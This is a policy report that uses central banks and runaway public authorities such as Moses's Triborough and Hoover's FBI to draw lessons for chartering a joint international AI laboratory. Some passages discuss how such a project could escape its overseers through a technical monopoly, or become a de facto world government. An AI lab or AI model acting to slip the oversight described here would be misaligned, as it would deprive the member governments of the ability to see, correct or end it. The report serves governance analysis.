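# Designed independence and escaped control: what central banks and runaway public authorities teach about chartering a joint AI project

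## Two ways a public body becomes independent

Governments hand some of their work to organisations that they do not direct from day to day. Central banks set interest rates, and public authorities build bridges and run ports. A public authority is a government-created corporation that usually has its own revenue and its own power to borrow. Each of these bodies has a charter, the statute or treaty that creates it and sets its purpose, powers and limits. It answers to overseers, which are the elected governments and legislatures, or the member states. How much freedom a charter should leave is an old question in public administration. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because governments have begun to plan AI laboratories that they would own or fund together, and these would need charters.

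The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, and the Triborough Bridge Authority, which built and ran toll bridges in New York City from the 1930s under the official Robert Moses, were independent in similar ways. Neither relied on a legislature for yearly funding, because the Federal Reserve earns interest on the bonds it holds and the authority collected tolls. Both employed experts whom few outsiders could contradict. No one could legally dismiss a Federal Reserve governor or a Triborough commissioner at will. Yet writers on government usually treat the Federal Reserve as accountable, despite disputes over its interest rates, and Moses's authority as a body that escaped control.

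A standard definition of independence does not distinguish designed independence from escaped control. In *Unelected Power*, the former central banker Paul Tucker (2018) counted an agency as independent if neither the legislature nor the elected executive has day-to-day influence over it. His criteria were that the agency controls its policy instruments, its policymakers have job security, and its budget does not come up for a vote every year. The Federal Reserve qualifies, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, does not, because Congress keeps some leverage by voting on its budget every year. Moses's authority would also qualify, because it decided what to build, its commissioners had secure terms, and tolls kept it out of the city's budget.

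The two kinds of independence differ in where the freedom came from and whether anyone can take it back. With *designed independence*, a law shields a public body from day-to-day political direction on stated terms, which lawmakers can still change. With *escaped control*, a public body is free from its overseers in practice, although no one deliberately granted that freedom and the overseers can no longer easily end it.

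A grant of independence counts as designed if its terms are on paper and a later legislature can rewrite them, even if the grant was badly judged. Tucker thought that the degree of insulation an agency gets is rarely principled and mostly reflects the balance of political forces when the law passed. A body can also meet both conditions at once. Triborough's lawful charter gave it some real independence, and it gained the rest of its freedom on top of that. The word "easily" is also debatable. As Tucker pointed out, laws in the United States are hard to pass and just as hard to change or repeal, so even an ordinary statute can outlast the majority that wanted it.

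An outside observer can't tell whether a legislature that has left its central bank alone for thirty years is content with it or unable to control it. The difference shows only when overseers try to intervene, so conflicts are better evidence than years without them.

One overseer can also have too much control. *Capture* is control of a body by one government, faction or interest against the terms of its charter. In everyday political writing the word mostly describes an industry that has won over its regulator, but here it also covers a president who takes over a central bank or a member state that takes over a joint laboratory.

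A current American case shows how much depends on the phrase "against the terms of its charter". In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held that presidents may fire the heads of independent agencies at will, even where a statute requires a cause. *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports that the justices made one exception, for the Federal Reserve. They let Lisa Cook, one of its governors, stay in office while she fights President Trump's attempt to fire her over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. According to ABC News' *Supreme Court blocks Trump, for now, from firing Fed Board member* (2026), the court did so because Trump had not given Cook the protections the law entitled her to. Removing her would be a use of the charter if the allegations are true and serious enough, but attempted capture if they are a pretext for gaining a vote on interest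 rates. Because the act is the same in both cases, a drafter cannot simply ban it and has to settle who judges the cause and by what procedure.

The two dangers also call for opposite rules. A rule that makes leaders hard to dismiss protects a central banker from a president who wants low interest rates before an election, but it gives the same protection to an official like Robert Moses who has escaped public control.

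### Three central banks

Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. The Fed sets short-term interest rates for the dollar, supervises many American banks and lends to banks in a panic. The president nominates the seven governors of its board in Washington, subject to the Senate's consent, and twelve regional reserve banks share in the decisions on interest rates. Reuters' *Supreme Court rejects Trump’s bid to fire Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026) describes Trump's move against Cook as the first attempt by a president to remove a Fed official since the bank's founding. Congress can rewrite the charter by ordinary statute, as it did in 1977 when it set the goals that the bank still pursues.

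The Bundesbank was the central bank of West Germany and, from 1990, of united Germany. The federal parliament created it by statute in 1957, and it set interest rates for the Deutsche Mark until the euro was introduced at the start of 1999. The statute freed it from the government's instructions. The constitution required a central bank but not an independent one, so for most of the Bundesbank's life an ordinary parliamentary majority could have ended its independence, though none did. Tucker noted that German constitutional law formally leaves no room for independent agencies, and that the Bundesbank became an exception only after the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set up the euro. For about thirty-five years, German politicians left the bank alone mainly because interfering with it would have hurt them politically in a country that remembered hyperinflation.

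The member states of the European Union created the European Central Bank (ECB) through the Maastricht Treaty, and it has set interest rates for the euro countries, now 21, since January 1999. Six executives and the heads of the national central banks make its main decisions together. Its charter is part of the EU treaties, and all 27 member states must agree to and ratify any change, except to some technical articles.

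That makes the ECB hard to classify under the definitions above. Lawmakers can still change its charter, but any one of 27 governments can block them. In *How the European Central Bank and Other Independent Agencies Reveal a Gap*, Tucker saw a principled case for giving the bank an especially tight mandate, with a narrow goal and firm limits on the means. He also saw that such a mandate fits poorly with the bank's actual role as the euro area's emergency economic actor. The bank took on that role partly because elected governments were slow. Gaining freedom of action this way, without anyone deliberately granting it, moves the bank some way towards escaped control, even if its leaders never wanted that freedom. A joint AI project founded by treaty would start from the same position.

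The Triborough Bridge Authority under Moses and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) under J. Edgar Hoover, its director until 1972, instead became independent by escaping control.

### What a joint AI project would be

In this report, a joint AI project is a proposed organisation through which several states would develop the most advanced AI together. It differs from an international regulator, which would inspect or license what companies build. The usual argument for a joint project is scale. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) starts from the premise that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that several together can keep some real choice. A separate argument, based on safety, is that states have less reason to race each other if the most dangerous work happens in one place under joint control.

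*The International AGI Project Series* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes what a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) might look like. AGI is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Earlier writers mostly took as their models the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought prefers Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, and proposes that the United States lead a similar body for AGI.

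By December 2026 one joint AI project had official backing, though on a modest scale. On 2 December seven states (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative. According to the French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), it is to be an open, non-profit laboratory for research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing power than universities have. It is to start with more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have initially committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, which is equivalent to running about 11,400 of them day and night.

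Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027 and will work on frontier models. Its legal body does not exist yet, but the Commission has promised to speed up approval of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal form that lets EU member states own and run a digital project together. At least seven governments therefore already face the question of how to draft the charter. The larger idea of a single project covering most of the world's frontier development seems to be discussed only in research notes, and no government appears to have formally proposed it.

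Two other initiatives from 2026 sound similar, but they concern rules for AI and would not have governments build it together. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. In June, at a lunch with leaders of the G7 countries, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies, proposed an American-led alliance to set AI rules. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, found no binding result.

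Events in 2026 illustrated the danger of capture by showing governments outside the United States how exposed they were. Anthropic had just extended its most capable model, Mythos, to institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to its more limited public version. Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment report in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026) that Washington also barred OpenAI from releasing a new model to the public, and later lifted both restrictions. These were private American companies, and no partner state had a vote. But the US government's power came from its jurisdiction over the companies and their machines, and a host state would have the same power over a joint laboratory on its soil unless the charter and the physical arrangements removed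 it.

One member can hold more power than the others without capturing the project. Under Forethought's plan, the United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would have real influence over a fairly small number of decisions. If the members agree to that in the charter, the American lead is part of the design. Capture would begin when the United States took over decisions that the charter reserves for all of them. The same applies to companies. AMD may sell chips to the European laboratory without capturing it, but a partner that used its money to steer the research against the charter would be capturing it.

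Escape is harder to picture, and the most dramatic version is speculative. Forethought considers what would happen if AI began to improve AI so fast that the first project to reach AGI became, in practice, a world government. It concludes that a coalition of democracies should build AGI under explicitly interim arrangements. The problem does not depend on that scenario. Forethought observes that proposals for an international project to manage the risks of advanced AI generally require all frontier development to happen inside it. The project would then have a *technical monopoly*, meaning that only the body itself has the skills, data or equipment needed to do its work or to judge it. A minister who doubted its safety reports would have no rival laboratory to ask. Triborough ran bridges, a far more ordinary technology, and still became too strong for its overseers.

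The historical cases fit this future body imperfectly. Anyone can look up an interest rate on the day a central bank sets it and measure inflation a few months later, but a laboratory can keep a new model secret for months. The Federal Reserve, the Bundesbank, Triborough and the FBI also each answered to governments within one country. Their histories provide a good deal of evidence about escape and about capture by a president or a party. Of these cases, only the ECB provides direct evidence about capture by one member state.

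### Seeing, correcting and ending

The practical test for each feature of a charter is whether the overseers can still see what the body they created is doing, correct it and, if necessary, end it, since even a legally elegant feature can leave them powerless.

Overseers can see what a body is doing and what it plans if they have at least one source that the body does not control. A yearly report by the body's own staff helps somewhat, but the staff can leave things out. Overseers can correct the body if they can change a decision, a leader or the mandate in time to matter. In theory, member states can correct the ECB by changing the treaty, which takes 27 ratifications. For an AI laboratory whose models improve every few months, a correction that slow would usually come too late.

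The overseers must hold the powers to see what the body does, correct it and end it jointly, under the charter's voting rule. Otherwise a body captured by one member could pass the test. A host government that can read all the laboratory's files, replace its director and switch off its power supply has all three powers, even if its partners have none. A clause should therefore pass only if the members together can use it against the body and no single member can use it against the others.

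Ending a public body means closing it or moving its work elsewhere, with no more disruption than its overseers would accept. American politicians have ended a central bank twice. The First and Second Banks of the United States had twenty-year federal charters, which expired in 1811 and 1836 after no renewal became law. The Federal Reserve's original charter also had a twenty-year limit, which Congress removed in 1927. Congress could still abolish the Federal Reserve by statute, but another institution would have to start managing the dollar immediately, and a power to end a body is of little use if nobody has planned for what follows.

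## How public authorities escaped political control

Congress gave its first two central banks an end date, and New York's legislature did much the same for the Triborough Bridge Authority. According to Baruch College's *MTA Bridges and Tunnels*, the legislature created the authority in 1933 to build one bridge, after the Depression had halted the city's attempts. The authority was to sell bonds to private investors, build the bridge, repay the investors from tolls and then close. Gotham Gazette describes most authorities of the period as having a single purpose and a limited life.

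Triborough has now existed for more than ninety years, and the rule for closing it is still law. Under Section 552 of the New York Public Authorities Law, it exists for five years "and thereafter until" it has met its liabilities and paid off its bonds, at which point nearly all its property passes to the city.

### Triborough: tolls, refinancing and covenants

Tolls brought in far more than the bridge cost to maintain. An authority in that position can pay its debts early and close, or it can borrow more. Suppose, with invented figures, that it owes $80 million at 4 percent interest and has $8 million a year left after upkeep. It could pay off the debt in about thirteen years. But the same $8 million a year would cover the payments on about $158 million of new forty-year bonds. The authority could sell those, pay off the old $80 million and spend the other $78 million on a second bridge,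 which would bring in its own tolls.

Robert Moses, who joined the authority in 1934 and led it until 1968, chose to borrow. A skilled drafter of statutes, he wrote amendments in the late 1930s that let the authority replace its bonds with new ones before they fell due, and the legislature passed them. The closing rule remained law, but Moses could now postpone the closing date for as long as investors would lend to the authority. Triborough's present parent, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), still has a similar power. The law on the New York State Senate's website lets it refinance Triborough's bonds whether or not they have matured.

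The bonds also protected him from a hostile legislature, which might otherwise have taken the authority's powers away. A *bond covenant* is a binding promise to lenders, which later legislation may be unable to undo. The US Constitution's Contract Clause forbids states to pass laws that impair the obligation of contracts. If a bond contract includes the authority's power to set tolls and run its bridges, a state that removes that power breaks the contract. New York law still contains such promises. The New York State Senate's *Agreement of the state* sets out a pledge to Triborough and its bondholders not to limit or alter the powers that the law has given the authority. Another section promises holders of bonds issued after 1 January 1940 protection from competing bridges, tunnels and roads. Unlike an ordinary agency, Triborough could keep its powers without a majority's consent for as long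 as it had debts.

The mayor also had a formal check on Moses, the power to appoint the commissioners. In *The Power Broker* (1974), his biography of Moses, the journalist Robert Caro explained why mayors did not use it. Triborough spent about $1 million a year on public relations retainers, legal fees and insurance commissions, and Moses distributed this money among city and state politicians according to their rank. Banks, unions and contractors wanted his projects to go ahead. Newspapers praised him for forty years, and reporters could not easily check whether he deserved it because courts let authorities keep their records closed, as private companies could.

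Moses also held up to twelve city and state posts at once, and threatened to resign from them when a politician opposed him. On the day Robert Wagner became mayor in 1954, Moses pushed an appointment form for one of those posts across the desk, and Wagner signed it. President Franklin Roosevelt tried to force Moses out but backed down when the public sided with Moses.

Moses's threat to resign eventually failed. In late 1962 Governor Nelson Rockefeller asked him to give up one state post, Moses offered to resign from all five, and Rockefeller let him. *How The Sound Was 'Saved'*, a student paper from MIT, notes that Moses kept his city posts, of which Triborough was the most important. In 1967 Rockefeller proposed merging Triborough into what became the MTA and spending its surplus on public transport. The bondholders threatened to sue. Their trustee was Chase Manhattan Bank, which the governor's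 brother David ran. Zack Friedman's essay on Caro's book relates Caro's view that the bondholders had a good chance of winning, which would have kept Moses in power, but that the threat was mysteriously dropped. If Caro is right, removing Moses required a governor whose family controlled the bondholders' trustee.

The merger took effect in 1968. The state kept Triborough but put the MTA's board in charge of it, and politicians have since shown that they can stop Triborough from acting. In June 2024 Governor Kathy Hochul halted Manhattan's congestion charge, which Triborough was about to start collecting. The charge began only in January 2025, at a lower rate that Hochul had proposed.

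### The Port Authority: a promise that two states could not take back

Nobody knew for certain how firmly a covenant could bind a modern legislature until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States Trust Company of New York v. New Jersey* in 1977. The case concerned the Port of New York Authority, now the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which the two states had created by compact in 1921. The authority could not levy taxes or borrow on either state's credit, so it depended on tolls, rents and bonds. The states had strong formal control over it. Each governor appointed half the commissioners and could veto their actions, and the two legislatures could change the authority's powers if both agreed.

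New Jersey and New York, which oversaw the authority together, often did not agree. In 1927 New Jersey's legislature told the authority to plan for passenger trains. New York's legislature did the same in 1928, but Governor Al Smith vetoed the bill, and a trial court later found that his veto ended such efforts for thirty years. Either state could block a new instruction, so when they disagreed, the authority could carry on as before. A joint AI project would have the same weakness, and it would probably be worse because the project would have more members.

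The authority did not want passenger railways because they lost money. Austin Tobin, its executive director from 1942 to 1972, built its reputation on sound credit. The authority fought a 1958 New Jersey bill that would have made it run commuter trains, and the bill failed. In response to the bill, the authority also promised in its bond contracts not to sell bonds for a new facility without first certifying that they would not materially harm its credit.

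In 1962 the states themselves made a much stronger promise. They wanted the authority to take over a bankrupt commuter railway under the Hudson River, now called PATH, and to build the World Trade Center. To reassure investors, they passed a covenant with the bondholders. It barred the authority from spending its pledged revenue on further passenger railways unless a new line paid for itself or the combined losses stayed below one-tenth of the authority's main reserve fund.

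This left almost no room from the start. The reserve fund held $69 million, so the limit was $6.9 million a year, and the authority expected PATH to lose about $6.6 million. By 1973 the fund had grown to $173 million and the limit to about $17 million, but the fare was still 30 cents and PATH was losing $24.9 million. The authority therefore could not sell bonds for any new passenger line that needed a subsidy. The states dropped the covenant for future bonds in 1973 and for existing bonds in 1974, during the oil crisis.

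A bank that held some of the bonds sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for it, four to three. Courts usually defer to legislatures on economic questions, but the majority would not defer fully to a state deciding whether to honour its own debts, since a government "can always find a use for extra money". A state may break such a promise only if doing so is reasonable and necessary for an important public purpose. The majority thought the repeal unnecessary, because the states could have loosened the formula or taxed petrol and parking to pay for trains. It also thought the repeal unreasonable, because it was already well known in 1962 that commuter railways lose money.

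The states could still free themselves from the covenant. They could compensate the bondholders or obtain the consent of 60 percent of them, although New Jersey itself considered obtaining consent impracticable. They could also leave the covenant out of new bonds, as they had done in 1973. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, pointed out that this last route was slow, because the bonds already sold would keep the covenant in force until about 2007, forty-five years after the vote. He also cited the trial court's finding that the repeal had lowered the price of the bonds only briefly. On that evidence, the ruling protected investors from a loss that was hard to detect, and it did so by stopping two elected legislatures from changing transport policy.

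Both legislatures knowingly voted for the covenant, so it isn't a clear case of escape. But it meets only half the definition of designed independence, because later lawmakers could not change its terms. The majority did hold that a state cannot bargain away its power to protect health and safety. A promise to lenders to keep a dangerous facility running therefore could not stop the state from closing it on those grounds. A laboratory founded by treaty would fall outside this American doctrine, so its founders would have to write their own safety exception into any loan agreement.

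The Port Authority was later an example of capture by one member. In September 2013, allies of New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, including two officials at the authority, closed access lanes to the George Washington Bridge to punish a local mayor who had not endorsed the governor. The authority's executive director, a New York appointee, reopened the lanes after four days. The authority's tolls and covenants had not protected it against a handful of people from one of its two owner states.

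### The FBI: a director whose superiors did not want to know

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI for 48 years, from 1924 until he died in office in 1972, under eight presidents. He did so even though the Bureau had no income from tolls or bonds, Congress voted on its budget every year, and the attorney general was his superior.

Hoover made himself useful to people who might otherwise have controlled him. The Bureau kept the national fingerprint files, ran a crime laboratory and trained local police officers, who could not easily get these services elsewhere. Presidents benefited too. The Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976, found that from Franklin Roosevelt's time on, Hoover and several presidents bypassed the attorney general and dealt with each other directly. White House officials asked for and received reports on political opponents,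 which made it awkward for them to object to how the Bureau gathered information. Hoover's files also gave other politicians reason to fear him.

Nicholas Katzenbach, attorney general in the mid-1960s, told the committee that Hoover was "uniquely successful in having it both ways". The attorney general was formally responsible for the FBI and so took the criticism, while Hoover's popularity protected him from the attorney general.

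The surveillance of Martin Luther King shows how a formal check can weaken. The FBI needed the attorney general's approval to tap a telephone. In October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved taps on King at his current address or any future one, and the Bureau took this to include hotel rooms and friends' homes where King stayed. Kennedy had asked for an evaluation after 60 days. The Bureau never sent it and he did not complain, perhaps because his brother, the president, was killed a month after the tap began. The FBI needed no approval for hidden microphones until 1965, and it kept placing them in King's hotel rooms for nearly two years.

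COINTELPRO, the FBI's covert programme to disrupt political groups, became public in 1971, but the Justice Department did not investigate it until 1974, and even then agreed to work from summaries that the FBI prepared. One summary described a plan to send the leader of the Blackstone Rangers, a Chicago gang, an anonymous letter that might "drive a wedge" between his group and the Black Panthers. In the original document, the letter was to tell him that the Panthers had a "hit out" for him, and the FBI office noted that this might lead to reprisals. Anyone who oversees an AI laboratory through summaries by its own staff could miss something just as serious.

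Congress also showed little interest in scrutinizing the FBI. According to an FBI memorandum, the chairman of a Senate subcommittee investigating electronic surveillance in 1966 promised not to embarrass the bureau and agreed not to call its witnesses.

The Church Committee found that the agencies had deliberately concealed activities from their overseers, but also that presidents and attorneys general had given vague orders to watch "subversive" people, set no limits and ignored clear warnings. Some of the checks worked when an attorney general used them. In 1965 Katzenbach introduced prior approval and regular review for microphone surveillance, although he sometimes learned of a microphone only after agents had installed it. His successor, Ramsey Clark, repeatedly refused requests for surveillance. This qualifies my reading of "escape", because much of Hoover's freedom came from superiors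 who had the legal power to direct him and preferred not to use it.

Outsiders did more than Hoover's superiors to end the abuses. In March 1971 activists broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent its files to newspapers. Hoover shut down COINTELPRO the next month. The committee found that many abusive operations stopped only after Congress or the press exposed them or threatened to.

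### Rickover: two superiors and a friendly Congress

The political scientist Eugene Lewis compared Hoover and Moses with Admiral Hyman Rickover in *Public Entrepreneurship* (1980). Rickover led the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme from the late 1940s until 1982. He held posts in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of reactors. He formally had two superiors, but each supervised only part of his work, and he could resist an order from one by citing a requirement from the other.

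The Navy could ordinarily remove an officer by not promoting him, since anyone the selection boards passed over twice normally had to retire. The boards passed over Rickover in 1951 and 1952. Members of Congress admired him and wanted the nuclear submarine he was building, so they held up other officers' promotions until the Navy gave way and made him a rear admiral in 1953. After he reached the usual retirement age in the 1960s, he stayed on through a series of two-year extensions. By then he had personally chosen and trained a generation of officers for nuclear ships, and few people above him could question his engineering.

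John Lehman, President Reagan's secretary of the navy, declined to extend Rickover's service again, and Rickover left in January 1982, aged 82. His superiors could have let his service lapse every two years, since no contract or statute prevented it. For a long time they didn't, because it would have been too damaging politically and many of them thought he was doing the job well.

### The Tennessee Valley Authority: self-financing with limits

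The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is the mildest of these cases. Congress created it in 1933 as a federal corporation to control floods and generate electricity in a poor region of the South. At first it needed money from Congress to build power stations. A 1959 law let it sell bonds against its electricity revenue instead, so Congress lost its main check on the power programme, the yearly vote on funding. TVA's board also set prices without a regulator's approval.

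This freedom let the board make a very large mistake. From the mid-1960s the board planned seventeen nuclear reactors, but demand for electricity grew much more slowly than TVA had forecast. TVA cancelled eight reactors in the early 1980s, and its customers had to pay for the unfinished work. In 1985 it shut down all five of its operating reactors because of safety problems.

Congress had kept two limits, however. The 1959 law confined TVA's sales to roughly the area it already served and capped its bonds, at first at $750 million. TVA had to return to Congress whenever it wanted a higher cap. Congress agreed each time, up to $30 billion in 1979, so the cap restrained TVA only weakly, but lawmakers never lost the power to enforce it. The president also kept control of the board, and TVA's financial independence did not prevent him from acting alone. In spring 2025 President Trump dismissed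 enough directors to leave the board without a quorum.

### Which features central banks share

The table compares the five cases with the central banks. "In practice" means that someone could legally have replaced the leader, but nobody did for decades. Bold type marks the features central banks share with the bodies that escaped control.

| Feature | Triborough | Port Authority | Hoover's FBI | Rickover's programme | TVA | Central banks |
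|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own revenue | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | **Yes** |
| Power to borrow | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, up to a cap | Not needed, as they create money |
| Open-ended tenure | In practice | In practice | Yes | In practice | No | No |
| Technical monopoly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | **Partly** |
| Several posts | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Outside protectors | Banks, unions, press | Bondholders | Presidents, Congress, press | Congress | Regional politicians | **Public opinion, investors** |
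| Control over its own charter | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |

Revenue, expertise and powerful friends don't by themselves explain why these authorities escaped political control and central banks did not, because central banks have all three. Hoover and Rickover escaped while depending on yearly appropriations, so independent revenue isn't necessary. Central banks differ more clearly in how long their leaders serve and who writes their rules. Their leaders have fixed terms, often ending in different years, and a central bank cannot rewrite its own statute by selling a bond, whereas Moses could come close to doing so. The FBI also partly set its own limits, because its superiors let it decide what counted as subversive.

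I would not put much weight on any single row, and several cells are judgement calls. Still, TVA fits the pattern. It had revenue and large debts, but its directors served limited terms and Congress kept control of the statute, and it escaped political control less completely than the others.

### The repairs

In 1976 Congress limited FBI directors to a single term of ten years. The rule has prevented another Hoover. Only Robert Mueller has served longer than ten years, and he needed a special law in 2011 to stay for two more. But ten years is a maximum, and a president can still dismiss a director at any time, as Bill Clinton did in 1993 and Donald Trump did in 2017. The limit therefore helps keep directors from escaping political control, but it doesn't protect the bureau from capture by a president.

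The rules on what the FBI may investigate are less secure. Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines in 1976, and the new Senate Select Committee on Intelligence worked towards a statutory charter for the intelligence agencies. But Congress never passed a full charter for the FBI, so a later attorney general can rewrite much of the rules.

The reform of Rickover's programme was more careful. The day after Rickover retired, President Reagan issued an executive order giving the director an eight-year term, which the two departments in charge could agree to shorten or extend. The director kept a post in both the Navy and the civilian agency, because both still had an interest in safe reactors. Congress later wrote the arrangement into law.

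New York took much longer. Its Public Authorities Accountability Act of 2005 required independent audits, fuller public reports and training for board members, and set up an office to monitor authorities' budgets. A second law, in 2009, made that office independent and gave it the power to investigate an authority, censure it publicly and recommend dismissing its directors. Under that law, board members also owe a legal duty to the authority and its mission, and the state comptroller can review some large contracts in advance. The two laws address the secrecy of Moses's records fairly directly. They do less to help the state correct an authority's conduct, since the office can only recommend a dismissal, and they do not change existing bond covenants. Neither law gives an authority a closing date that refinancing cannot postpone.

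### Was the insulation worth it?

Caro himself supplied the best-known defence of Moses. In the book's introduction, he estimated that Moses's projects evicted close to half a million people, but he also conceded that New York had failed to build what it needed before and after Moses, under both reform and machine mayors. He would not say that the city would have been better off without Moses. Randolph's *Robert Moses, Builder, Left Behind His Power Tool* reports that city and state officials still ask whether anyone can build something big in New York without the sort of power Moses had.

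Historians have since assigned some of Moses's credit and blame to other people and programmes. *Robert Moses and the Modern City* (Ballon and Jackson, 2015) describes a recovery in his reputation and connects the destruction of the 1950s with three big national programmes for highways, urban renewal and public housing. City Journal calls Moses the creation of the planning philosophy behind a regional plan that prominent New Yorkers published in 1929. If other people had already drawn up the plans and Washington was paying for much of the work, Moses's escape from political control explains less of the harm, but it may also have been less necessary for the building.

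Rickover makes a better case for insulation. His first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955, years earlier than many in the Navy had thought possible, and the programme's reactors have an excellent safety record. Yet the programme kept that record after 1982 under directors with fixed terms. It needed highly trained staff and protection from interference, but apparently not a leader nobody could replace.

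All five cases are in this section because control failed or because someone said it had, so they can show how an escape works but not how often it happens. Randolph counted about 640 authorities in New York, many with their own revenue and debts, and hardly any produced a figure like Moses. Failure to close seems far more common. *Cranking the Debt Machine*, in City Journal, reports no known case of a state authority going out of business, although the legislature had meant such bodies to be temporary.

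## Deciding whether a task should be made independent

Public bodies rarely close, so a legislature needs a good reason to create one that it will not direct. The argument that won over economists, and then parliaments around the world, is that a government can sometimes get a better result by giving up the power to break its promises. People also often cite expertise.

### A promise that nobody believes

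Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with houses on a flood plain. Suppose it would be best for society if nobody built there, because protecting the houses costs too much. The government can announce that it will never pay for dams. But once people have built there, dams become the best policy. People foresee this, so they build on the flood plain and the government pays for the dams.

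This problem is called *time inconsistency*. Even when a promise is the best one to make now, the government will be tempted to break it later, so nobody believes it. Kydland and Prescott assumed a government that wants what its citizens want and knows what its policies will do. It still fails, because people have already decided where to live by the time it acts.

As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences recounts in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), Robert Barro and David Gordon built a theory of inflation on this idea in 1983. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than that, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people and output rises. A government that dislikes inflation but wants more output than the economy normally produces tries to make this loss as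 small as possible:

L = ½π² + ½λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is expected inflation, and π − πᵉ is the extra output from surprise inflation. The government wants extra output of k, and λ is the weight it gives to output relative to inflation.

Let λ be 0.5 and k be 4. If the government promises zero inflation, everyone believes the promise and the government keeps it, the loss is ½ × 0.5 × 4² = 4. But once people have agreed their wages, the government can do better by breaking its promise. Its best choice is π = λ(πᵉ + k)/(1 + λ), where πᵉ is the inflation people expect. If they expect zero, the best choice is 1.33 percent, which reduces the loss to 2.67.

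Workers can do this calculation too, so they will not expect zero inflation. If they expect 1.33 percent, the government's best choice rises to 1.78, and if they expect 1.78, it rises to 1.93. The process settles at λk, which is 2 percent. At that rate the government does what people expect, so it gains no output. The loss is ½ × 2² + ½ × 0.5 × 4² = 6, compared with 4 under a believed promise. A government that cared twice as much about output would end up with 4 percent inflation and still gain no output.

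Reputation can solve part of the problem. With these numbers, cheating saves the government 1.33 this year. If people then expect 2 percent inflation for a year before trusting the government again, it loses an extra 2 next year. It will keep its promise only if it gives next year's losses more than two-thirds the weight of this year's, and a government about to face an election may not.

Kydland and Prescott preferred fixed rules, perhaps with a delay before any change to them took effect. But a simple rule, such as a fixed inflation rate, leaves a government unable to respond to unforeseen events.

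### A banker who cares more about inflation

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed that society keep some of that flexibility by appointing a "conservative" central banker, one who gives more weight to inflation than society does. If the banker's weight on output is 0.1 instead of 0.5, people expect inflation of only 0.4 percent, because they know the banker has little desire to surprise them. Measured by society's weights, the loss falls from 6 to 4.08.

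A banker who put no weight on output would bring the loss down to 4, but would also do nothing when an oil shock put people out of work. To account for this, suppose random shocks move output with a standard deviation of 2 points. A banker who puts weight b on output lets a fraction 1/(1 + b) of each shock affect output, so a smaller b means lower inflation but bigger swings in output.

| Who sets policy | Average inflation (%) | Swings in output | Loss without shocks | Average loss with shocks |
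|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, weight 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 6 | 6.67 |
| Conservative banker, weight 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.82 | 4.08 | 4.92 |
| Banker who ignores output | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Banker with society's weight and an adjusted target | 0 | 1.33 | 4 | 4.67 |

Rogoff's ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight. In this example, the best weight on output is about 0.08, and it would be higher if the shocks were larger.

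The bottom row shows an alternative that Lars Svensson analysed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*. The banker shares society's concern for output but has to aim for inflation 2 points below the rate society wants. The temptation to cheat adds those 2 points back, so inflation ends up at the rate society wants and the banker can still respond fully to shocks. At least in this simple model, setting a well-chosen target works better than appointing an official with unusually strict views.

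In these models, independence has no effect by itself. De Haan and Eijffinger point out in *The politics of central bank independence* (2016) that an independent bank with the government's preferences would follow the government's policies, and that a strict banker who had to obey the government would make no difference either. A charter for an AI project would likewise have to settle both what its independent officials are trying to achieve and who can give them orders.

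Delegation also has a basic problem, because a legislature that can change the charter can still break its promise. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) quotes a children's story in which Frog ties up a box of cookies and puts it on a high shelf so that he and Toad will stop eating them, and Toad points out that they can climb the ladder. Delegation makes breaking the promise slower and more public. Designed independence should do no more than that, because a promise that lawmakers could never take back would resemble the Port Authority's covenant.

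### Did independent central banks lower inflation?

In the 1970s, rich countries all faced the same jumps in oil prices, but inflation averaged 4.9 percent a year in West Germany and 12.6 percent in Britain. Economists wondered whether the countries' central banks explained the difference. The early studies, which the Congressional Research Service reviewed in *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, mostly scored the banks' statutes for independence and compared the scores with inflation.

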